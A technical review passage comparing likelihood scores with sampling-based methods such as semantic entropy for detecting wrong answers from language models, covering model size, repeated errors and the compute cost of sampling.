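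Lower average uncertainty also doesn't show that a larger model's samples agree more on wrong answers, because larger models get more questions right and samples agree more on those. Kuhn and colleagues found that OPT's samples formed an average of 1.89 clusters for correct answers and 3.89 for wrong ones. If those averages stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 40 to 70 per cent, the overall average would fall from 3.09 to 2.49 clusters. Lower uncertainty also doesn't make a model better calibrated, contrary to what Ou and colleagues suggest, since a model that always gave the same answer to a question would have zero semantic entropy at any accuracy.

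The Llama 3.2 results also show that lower average uncertainty does not necessarily make sampling less effective. When the models reasoned before answering trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.776 at 1 billion parameters to 0.827 at 3 billion. The AUROC of sequence probability, which ranks answers in the same order as greedy likelihood, fell from 0.667 to 0.604. The sampling advantage therefore roughly doubled, from 0.109 to 0.223, although varied phrasing in the reasoning may have made likelihood perform worse. On the maths problems, the advantage fell from 0.018 to −0.010, a change well within the noise.

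*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests larger models but measures a different kind of agreement, between a model's answers to five versions of the same question. For each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, the five versions are the original and four paraphrases written by GPT-4. The table shows average agreement from 0 to 100, as scored by an entailment classifier and a paraphrase-detection classifier.

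| Tuned model | Agreement by entailment | Agreement by paraphrase detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 21.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 21.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 30.4 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 21.6 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 27.5 | 44.0 |

Agreement was higher at 70 billion parameters in both families, but it didn't rise between 7 and 13 billion. Even the largest models' answers were far from unanimous. The agreement scores combine right and wrong answers, so the rise may again partly reflect better accuracy.

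Rephrasing a question can expose an error that repeated sampling would miss. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model correctly answered early January when asked "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?", but answered around 4 July when asked at what point the Earth is nearest to the Sun. Ten samples from the second wording alone might all have given July.

### Repeated errors don't decline with size

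Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They tested tuned Qwen2.5 models at five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models at four sizes from 1 to 70 billion. They used questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. If every sample meant the same as the greedy answer, they counted it as a repeated, or "self-consistent", error.

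As the models grew, the number of varied errors fell sharply, while repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the repeated share $w$ must have risen. For example, if a small model makes 400 varied and 100 repeated errors, and a large one makes 100 of each, the repeated share rises from 20 to 50 per cent even though the number of repeated errors is unchanged.

It isn't clear why repeated errors persist. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they didn't test either explanation. The number of repeated errors could also stay steady because a larger model corrects some of them while growing more confident in other wrong answers, which turns varied errors into repeated ones.

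The low temperature makes samples agree more often, so the count is higher than it would be in many other studies. At a temperature of 1, the samples would disagree on some of these errors.

### Does likelihood catch repeated errors?

Tan and colleagues compared detectors on two test sets for each of four models. The errors in one set were all repeated, and those in the other were all varied. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The researchers length-normalised the likelihood score and computed semantic entropy from ten samples at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows AUROCs averaged over SciQ and TriviaQA.

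| Model | Likelihood, varied errors | Semantic entropy, varied errors | Likelihood, repeated errors | Semantic entropy, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.832 | 0.902 | 0.628 | 0.491 |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 0.798 | 0.865 | 0.607 | 0.406 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.687 | 0.868 | 0.497 | 0.462 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.700 | 0.892 | 0.520 | 0.493 |

Semantic entropy and likelihood both did much worse on repeated errors than on varied ones. Semantic entropy's performance dropped more, as its definition implies, because it measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Likelihood still weakly separated right answers from wrong ones for Llama and Mistral, but barely did so for the two Qwen models.

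Averaged over the four models, the sampling advantage was 0.128 on varied errors and −0.100 on repeated ones. If those values held at every size, raising the share of repeated errors from 20 to 50 per cent would cut the overall advantage from 0.082 to 0.014. This is the strongest argument so far that the advantage shrinks with size, and it applies even if likelihood scores don't improve.

The share of repeated errors that would erase sampling's advantage depends heavily on the model family. With the values in the table, the advantage reaches zero when repeated errors make up 25 per cent of all errors for Mistral, 34 per cent for Llama, and 84 and 87 per cent for the Qwen models. Likelihood is so weak on the Qwen models' repeated errors that a higher share of them mostly makes both scores worse.

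The argument also depends on each score's AUROC on each kind of error staying constant as models grow, which may be false. Aichberger and colleagues measured a larger advantage for the tuned Llama-3.1 model at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, whereas the argument predicts a smaller one. Their likelihood score wasn't divided by length, but against the length-normalised score the advantage still barely changed on full sentences.

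The test may also understate how well likelihood detects errors. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues report likelihood AUROCs of 0.715 on varied errors and 0.536 on repeated ones, so the AUROC over all errors can't exceed 0.715. Cao and colleagues, whose prompts contained examples of short answers, measured about 0.89 for length-normalised likelihood with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on the same dataset. If Tan and colleagues' models wrote longer answers, variation in wording could explain much of the difference. Likelihood might then also detect repeated errors better when answers are short.

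The correct answers apparently included some on which samples disagreed, and these tend to have lower likelihoods. Restricting the test to unanimous answers would exclude them and so raise likelihood's AUROC. For example, suppose they make up 10 per cent of the correct answers, and likelihood correctly ranks only 20 per cent of the pairs that match one of them with a repeated error. Removing them would then raise an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.60.

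That is close to the 0.603 that Liu measured for token entropy on questions whose samples all fell into one cluster. Token probabilities therefore seem to help a little in detecting errors among unanimous answers, though how much varies by model. No one has shown that likelihood detects these errors better as models grow. Between the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, its AUROC on repeated errors rose by 0.091 on SciQ and fell by 0.043 on TriviaQA.

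### False claims that follow other false claims

In long answers, an early mistake can lead a model to write further false claims that fit it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that semantic entropy partly fails to detect these later claims. In the test, four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual responses on 401 topics. Claude, Anthropic's model, split each response into claims and searched the web for support.

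To score one claim, Chakrabarti compared it with 25 responses to the same prompt. An entailment model classified each response as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score was the entropy over these three categories, which ranges from 0 to ln 3, or 1.10. The table compares the first unsupported claim in a response with later unsupported claims that directly followed another one.

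| Parameters | Entropy, first claim | Entropy, follow-on claims | Number of first claims | Number of follow-on claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on follow-on claims, with the largest relative drops in the two larger models. But follow-on claims fell from 86 to 69 per cent of the unsupported claims in the table, so the results don't show that a larger share of unsupported claims escapes detection as models grow.

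These results also don't show how well semantic entropy detects errors, because the test left out supported claims. If entropy also fell for supported claims later in a response, it could still separate them from unsupported claims as well as it does earlier in the response.

Entropy in this test can also be low because the model rarely makes a claim, not because it repeats an error. If one of 25 responses supports a claim and the other 24 don't mention it, the entropy is only 0.17, about the average for follow-on claims in the largest model. Such a claim is likely to be invented, yet it scores as nearly certain. Follow-on claims may often be of this kind.

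Chakrabarti also gives a theoretical reason for blindness, which would apply to likelihood too. It compares the model's token probabilities $p_M$ with those of a stronger model, $p_O$. For a token $v$ drawn from the weaker model, let $\delta = \ln p_M(v) - \ln p_O(v)$. The average squared difference splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\right)^2 + \text{Var}[\delta]$$

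The variance depends on the stronger model's probabilities, so nobody can compute it from the weaker model alone. Detectors that use only the weaker model's probabilities can still use anything that correlates with the variance, so the paper goes too far in concluding that they can't detect this part of the error. For example, the weaker model's token entropy rose with the variance at the first unsupported claim.

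The change in token entropy after a false claim begins suggests that likelihood has a similar weakness. In the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy jumped from 0.57 to 1.39 at the start of the first unsupported claim and soon settled at 0.63. In all four models, the jump shrank by half within one token, while the spread of $\delta$ took about three to five tokens to fall by half. Once a model has written a false premise, it may predict the following words easily, and their high probabilities are then weak evidence that they are true. The study didn't test a likelihood score on the claims, so its results don't establish which method misses more of the unsupported ones.

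### Combining likelihood with agreement

If likelihood retains some information about unanimous answers, a score could use disagreement where it exists and likelihood where it doesn't. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine the two by multiplication. They measure how much the given answer $y_*$ differs in meaning from $M$ samples, and multiply the average difference by a likelihood score:

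$$u = \underbrace{-\ln p(y_* \mid x)}_{\text{likelihood}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(1 - g(y_*, y^{(i)})\right)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

A small language model computes the similarity $g$, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means full equivalence. The disagreement part compares only the given answer with the samples, which worked better in tests than averaging the differences between all pairs of samples.

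The table shows prediction rejection ratios for greedy answers from three base models, averaged over TriviaQA, CoQA, school maths and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each ratio is computed for rejecting up to half of the answers.

| Base model | Semantic entropy | Greedy likelihood | Combined score | Gain over greedy likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.356 | 0.409 | 0.451 | 0.042 |
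| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.423 | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Falcon 3, 7 billion | 0.439 | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.036 |

Greedy likelihood beat semantic entropy on all three models, and adding sample agreement improved it further. In machine translation, the gains were larger, from 0.114 to 0.149. Samples can therefore help even when a purely sampling-based score performs worse than likelihood. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether this benefit changes with size.

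However, the formula doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. If every sample is fully equivalent to the given answer, the disagreement part is zero, so the product is zero no matter how improbable the answer was. For example, if all samples match the given answer on two questions with greedy likelihood scores of 0.1 and 0.7, both questions get a combined score of zero.

In practice, the similarity model may return 0.98 instead of 1 for answers that mean the same thing. If it did so for both questions, the combined scores would be 0.002 and 0.014, which preserves the order given by likelihood. But small differences in similarity would then greatly affect the combined scores. A question with a similarity of 0.97 would get three times the disagreement of one with 0.99, perhaps only because of phrasing.

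Adding the likelihood score to the sample agreement score would keep likelihood's ranking whenever all samples agree. Vashurin and colleagues found that addition did worse than multiplication overall, but they don't report separate results for unanimous answers, where addition has the clearest theoretical benefit. Del and colleagues averaged agreement with stated confidence, which also keeps the ranking by stated confidence when all samples agree.

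Any method that ranks unanimous answers needs information other than disagreement, and token probabilities aren't the only source. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, p(True) had an average AUROC of 0.664 on repeated errors, compared with 0.563 for likelihood. A probe, which like embedding regression is a classifier trained on the model's internal state, reached 0.807, but fell to 0.749 when the training and test questions came from different datasets. These results show the internal state contains information about repeated errors that the likelihood score doesn't capture.

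A second model can help because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's internal state, and combined the two probes. This raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.807 to 0.864.

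Even a small second model helped. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The second model only has to process the existing answer once, without generating any text.

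## What does sampling cost, and when is it worth paying for on a large model?

When a model gives short answers to a long prompt, drawing ten extra samples can add less than half to the compute needed for a single answer. When it reasons at length before each answer, ten extra samples increase the compute about tenfold. On large models, sampling had almost no advantage over likelihood scores for clear questions with short answers, but a considerably larger one for ambiguous questions. Newer methods need fewer samples, and some need none.

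### Counting the operations

For every token it reads or writes, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. With $P$ parameters and $n$ tokens, the cost is roughly

$$C \approx 2Pn$$

The rule leaves out some extra computation on very long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $P$ should count only the parameters used for each token.

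| Operations | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one 20-token answer | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Writing ten 20-token answers | 3.2 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| Reading a 500-token prompt | 8.0 × 10¹² | 7.0 × 10¹³ |

Ten samples from the small model take about as much computation as one answer from the large one, if the prompt is short enough to ignore. With a 500-token prompt, a 20-token greedy answer requires processing 520 tokens, most of them in the prompt. If the system stores its work on the prompt and reuses it, ten samples add only 200 tokens, or about 38 per cent. If it processes the prompt again for every sample, the total is eleven times the computation for the greedy answer alone.

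Answer length matters just as much. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that asking for a full sentence instead of the briefest possible answer multiplied the number of generated tokens by about six. With a reused 500-token prompt, ten answers would cost 8 per cent more than one if each were four tokens long, and 46 per cent more if each were a 24-token sentence.

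The time and money needed for sampling don't always rise in proportion to the number of operations. Ten samples can run in parallel and share the work of loading the model's parameters from memory, so they needn't take ten times as long as one. The price, however, can rise proportionally more than the operation count. If a service charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, ten 20-token samples add 167 per cent to the price of a greedy answer to a 500-token prompt, even when the customer pays for the prompt only once.

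### Clustering and long reasoning

Semantic entropy also needs a second model to compare the answers. Ten answers require 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if none do, and each comparison is made in both directions. DeBERTa-large, which is often used to judge entailment, has about 0.4 billion parameters. If it processes 80 tokens per judgement, clustering takes between 1.2 × 10¹² and 5.8 × 10¹² operations. That is 4 to 21 per cent of the computation needed to generate the samples with the 70-billion-parameter model, and 36 to 180 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model.

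*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) describes all overhead beyond sampling as negligible. That is plausible for running time, because an entailment model processes a whole pair of answers at once, while generation proceeds token by token. It wouldn't hold for a large judge, since a 70-billion-parameter model making even the minimum of 18 judgements would use seven times as many operations as generating the samples. Sampling repetition avoids this problem because it only checks whether strings match.

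Sampling takes far more computation when the model reasons before answering. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 5,000 tokens before each answer, ten samples take 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, 250 times as many as ten 20-token answers. Reusing the prompt computation barely helps, because the prompt is a small part of the total. Reusing the reasoning as well would save nearly all the computation, but every answer would then follow from the same chain of thought, so the samples couldn't show whether a different one would change the answer. Combining agreement with stated confidence, which worked with two samples, is attractive here because it needs only one additional chain of thought.

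### How many samples does it take to beat likelihood?

Cole and colleagues repeated their test of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model with three, five and eight samples instead of ten. In the table, "answerable" again means the share of questions a system can answer at 80 per cent accuracy.

| Score | Clear, AUROC | Clear, answerable | Ambiguous, AUROC | Ambiguous, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
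| Likelihood | 0.843 | 44.2% | 0.731 | 17.4% |
| Repetition, 3 samples | 0.789 | 43.3% | 0.769 | 16.7% |
| Repetition, 5 samples | 0.811 | 45.0% | 0.801 | 24.3% |
| Repetition, 8 samples | 0.826 | 45.3% | 0.815 | 26.9% |
| Repetition, 10 samples | 0.830 | 45.4% | 0.821 | 26.2% |

On ambiguous questions, repetition across three samples beat likelihood on AUROC but didn't let the system answer more questions. With three samples, repetition can take only four values, so a system can't pick out the safest of the answers that all three samples match. Five samples gave 78 per cent of the ten-sample gain on both measures with half the sampling. On clear questions, repetition trailed likelihood on AUROC at every number of samples.

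The number of samples needed also depends on which sampling-based score is used. Sampling diversity, which counts distinct answers, needed eight samples to overtake likelihood on ambiguous questions. On questions whose answer depends on an unstated date or place, ten-sample repetition led likelihood by 0.040 and 0.041, less than half its lead on the other ambiguous questions. As before, the model's written interpretations may explain part of these leads.

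*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) tested very small sampling budgets on three tuned models. The table averages AUROCs over TriviaQA, SQuAD, SVAMP and questions from Google searches. The likelihood score comes from one answer generated at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.

| Model | Likelihood | Discrete semantic entropy, 2 samples | Discrete semantic entropy, 5 samples |
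|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.625 | 0.677 | 0.769 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.608 | 0.681 | 0.767 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.759 |

Two samples did better than likelihood on the smaller models but not on the largest, where likelihood scored higher on three of the four datasets. Likelihood did better on the largest model than on the smaller ones, while semantic entropy stayed about level, as the hypothesis predicts. But the models come from different families and generations, so something other than size may be responsible. Five samples still led likelihood by 0.081 on the largest model, though much of that lead comes from the maths problems in SVAMP. Without SVAMP, the lead is 0.035, compared with 0.121 and 0.140 on the smaller models.

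### From AUROC to fewer errors

Aichberger and colleagues also measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1's answers after discarding the most uncertain fifth, which is closer to what a user notices than AUROC is. The table again compares greedy likelihood with the best of five sampling-based scores, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model and answers | Sampling advantage, AUROC | Accuracy of kept answers, greedy likelihood | Accuracy of kept answers, best sampling-based score |
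|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short, word overlap | −0.017 | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| Base, short, marked by a model | −0.001 | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Base, full sentences | −0.078 | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| Tuned, short, word overlap | +0.007 | 82.3% | 81.9% |
| Tuned, short, marked by a model | +0.010 | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Tuned, full sentences | +0.038 | 71.5% | 72.1% |

Fairly large gaps in AUROC became differences of less than one percentage point. One reason is that only the membership of the discarded fifth matters, not the order of the answers within either group. Let $a$ be the accuracy over all answers and $w$ the share of discarded answers that are wrong. The accuracy of the kept answers is then

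$$\frac{a - 0.2\,(1 - w)}{0.8}$$

Raising $w$ by one percentage point therefore raises the accuracy of the kept answers by only a quarter of a point.

For full sentences from the tuned model, sampling gained 0.6 points. The system keeps 800 answers out of 1,000 questions, so it would make about five fewer errors after generating 10,000 extra sentences, or roughly 2,000 samples for each error avoided. The gain is small enough to be noise. On PaLM's ambiguous questions, drawing ten samples per question let the system answer 88 more questions per 1,000, which is 114 samples for each additional question answered. With five samples per question, each additional question answered took 72 samples.

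Even 2,000 samples may be worth paying for if they are short. At one dollar per million generated tokens, 2,000 sentences of 25 tokens cost five cents, which is little to pay to avoid an error in a medical answer. If each sample included 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the 2,000 samples would cost ten dollars.

The money spent on sampling might also improve accuracy more if it went towards a larger model. With short prompts, ten samples from the 8-billion-parameter model cost about as much as one answer from the 70-billion one. For the tuned 8-billion model, the answers kept by the best sampling-based score were 68.7, 78.1 and 65.3 per cent accurate under the three marking methods. The large model with greedy likelihood reached 82.3, 84.5 and 71.5 per cent. Long prompts weaken this argument because the small model processes them much more cheaply. With a 500-token prompt, a greedy answer and ten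 samples from the small model together cost about a sixth as much as one answer from the large one.

### Getting more out of each sample

The probabilities of the sampled answers usually come at no extra cost, and Ciosek and colleagues use them to set a minimum for the probability of each meaning. If $D_c$ is the set of distinct sampled answers in cluster $c$, then

$$p(c \mid x) \ge \sum_{s \in D_c} p(s \mid x)$$

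Suppose two samples both say "Paris", and only two meanings are possible. If the string "Paris" has probability 0.95, the entropy can't exceed 0.20. If it has probability 0.30, the entropy could be as high as 0.69. Discrete semantic entropy is zero in both cases. The new estimator averages the entropy over all distributions that fit the samples and give each meaning at least the probability of its sampled strings. It also allows for meanings that haven't appeared yet, using 200 training questions to estimate the typical number of meanings.

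With two samples, the estimator reached average AUROCs of 0.751, 0.763 and 0.733 on the three models in order of size, close to what discrete semantic entropy achieved with five samples. It can also work with one sample, where it is largely a likelihood score, because a single answer with a probability near one implies that the entropy is low.

The same calculation shows how uncertain the entropy estimate still is, so the system can stop sampling once the estimate is precise enough, which takes more samples for hard questions than for easy ones. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59 per cent as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy to match its AUROC, though another version of the abstract gives 53 per cent. On the 24-billion-parameter model, the method needed an average of at least three samples per question to beat both likelihood and p(True).

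Sun and colleagues add a way to search for answers with different meanings. Their method finds the tokens whose removal would change an answer's meaning most, replaces one of them with a likely alternative, and lets the model continue from there. An answer naming Vienna might become one naming Geneva. A weight corrects for the forced change. On TriviaQA, with an average of two samples, this raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.855 for Llama-3.1 8B and from 0.689 to 0.872 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Overall, when sample budgets were small, the method matched existing ones with about half as many samples. Many questions in the conversational dataset CoQA needed only one or two samples, while those in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, mostly used close to the maximum allowed.

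These AUROCs probably overstate how well sampling works. Sun and colleagues drew three answers to each question and marked the model wrong if any of them contradicted the reference. A model that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time would be marked right only 51 per cent of the time. The marking partly measures whether samples disagree, as semantic entropy does. The comparison also has no likelihood baseline, so it shows how to sample with less compute but not whether to sample.

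### Replacing the samples

Kossen and colleagues train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state during one answer. For each training question, they sample ten answers, compute the discrete semantic entropy and label it high or low. They then train the probe, a linear classifier, to predict that label. This doesn't require anyone to mark the training answers as right or wrong. A version that uses the internal state at the end of the question can predict the label before the model writes anything.

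Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state can avoid most of that. Training it on 2,000 questions takes as many samples as running semantic entropy on 2,000 live ones, but after that the probe adds almost no computation. In their tests, these probes generalised better to new tasks than probes trained directly on correctness, but they did not match the sampling-based methods. They also need access to the internal state, which usually means running an open model. Because they imitate semantic entropy, they are likely to miss the same errors it does, those that the model repeats in every sample.

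A better summary of the token probabilities may also narrow the gap. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and take the mean $\bar{h}$ and the maximum $h_{\max}$ over the answer. If $\hat{F}(z)$ is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers with an entropy of at most $z$, their calibrated entropy score is

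$$\sqrt{\hat{F}(\bar{h}) \cdot \hat{F}(h_{\max})}$$

Taking the maximum keeps a single doubtful name or date from being averaged away. The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight question-answering datasets for two of the ten models tested. Kernel language entropy is a sampling-based score that uses how similar answers are to each other instead of grouping them into clusters.

| Score | Answers needed | Llama 3, 8 billion | GPT-4o mini |
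|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Calibrated entropy score | One | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Several | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

On GPT-4o mini, perplexity beat semantic entropy on all eight datasets, so sampling for semantic entropy would have made error detection worse. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, so this result can't show how size affects the comparison. Across all ten models, the calibrated score did not differ significantly from the best sampling-based methods. Its results may be slightly inflated, because Villani and colleagues built the reference distribution from the same answers they tested. The score also works less well on answers of fewer than ten tokens.

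Sampling may have done poorly because tuned models can repeatedly give answers with the same meaning even when they are uncertain. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that drawing more samples or raising the temperature can produce more variety, but with more computation and less stable results.

### Sampling only the doubtful questions

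A system can compute greedy likelihood first and draw samples only when the score is close to the threshold for rejecting an answer, where samples are most likely to change the decision. If a fifth of questions fall in that range, drawing ten samples for each of them would raise the average cost in the earlier example with a reused prompt by about 8 per cent, compared with 38 per cent if every question were sampled. The 8 per cent figure is calculated rather than measured. This approach also misses wrong answers to which the model gave a high probability, because it never draws samples for them.

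Setting the range requires turning the score into a probability of error. *UCCI* (2026) describes one way to do this, for deciding when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. It measures the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens at each step, averages the gaps, and subtracts the average from one. It then uses a set of marked answers to fit a curve that gives an error rate for each score, with the constraint that the rate never falls as the score rises. It picks the cheapest threshold that meets the target on separate validation data. A system could use the same curve to decide when to sample. For example, it could answer directly when the chance of error is below 5 per cent, reject above 40 per cent, and sample in between.

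*Learning When to Sample* (2026) applies selective sampling to reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. After each sentence of the first chain of thought, the system computes the probability of each option. A separate model uses the history of these probabilities to estimate how likely the first answer is to be right, and the system generates more chains only if that estimate is too low. Skipping unnecessary chains saves the most compute on reasoning models because each chain takes so much of it.

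A related design sends doubtful cases to a larger model instead of drawing more samples. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested it on educational assessment with models from three developers. Compared with always using the large model, it cut costs by 76 per cent for Claude, 49 per cent for GPT and 81 per cent for Gemini. The loss in scoring quality was not statistically significant for Claude or GPT, but it was for Gemini, because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

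A low-compute first check therefore helps only if its score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that in three of four families of small models, the average token entropy was below 0.001 bits for both right and wrong answers, which makes it useless for deciding when to escalate. That figure is surprisingly low, since the branching factor of about 1.3 that Yang and colleagues measured in 8-billion-parameter models corresponds to about 0.4 bits per token. The prompts or the way of recording probabilities may have contributed.

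### Which services return token probabilities?

Likelihood scores are unavailable at any model size if the service doesn't return token probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues write that modern services typically provide them, while Villani and colleagues note that some providers do not. Villani and colleagues obtained them for four OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini and all three sizes of GPT-4.1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not provide token probabilities, so a developer has to check the documentation for the exact model.

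Greedy likelihood needs only the probability of each token the model wrote. Token entropy also needs the probabilities of the alternatives, but a service may return only the top few.

A user who can't see the model's probabilities can still estimate the likelihood of a short answer by sampling at a temperature of 1 and counting how often the answer appears. This takes as much compute as any other sampling-based score, and the estimate is imprecise. If an answer's true probability is 0.9, the estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.09. The Bayesian estimator of Ciosek and colleagues also loses its main advantage in this setting, because it relies on the probabilities of the sampled answers.

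### Choosing a score for a large model

The evidence suggests checking the following points in order.

1. If the service doesn't return token probabilities, start with five samples. Use sampling repetition for short answers and discrete semantic entropy for sentences.
2. If the model reasons before answering, compare the final answers of several samples and ignore the reasoning text. Two samples combined with stated confidence are a cheap starting point.
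3. If many questions are ambiguous, or the model writes other text before its answer, draw five samples and compare only the answers.
4. If the questions are clear and the answers short, use greedy likelihood without length normalisation, for base and tuned models alike.
5. If the answers are full sentences, use greedy likelihood for a base model. For a large tuned model, try sampling as well, since it led there in the Llama-3.1 experiment.

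A trial on a few hundred graded questions from the intended use is more useful than results from another model. Suppose a system keeps 400 of 500 answers, and the two scores disagree about 40 of those. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about one percentage point. The trial would detect a gain of four points, which could justify sampling, but not a gain of half a point, which matters only where errors have very serious consequences.
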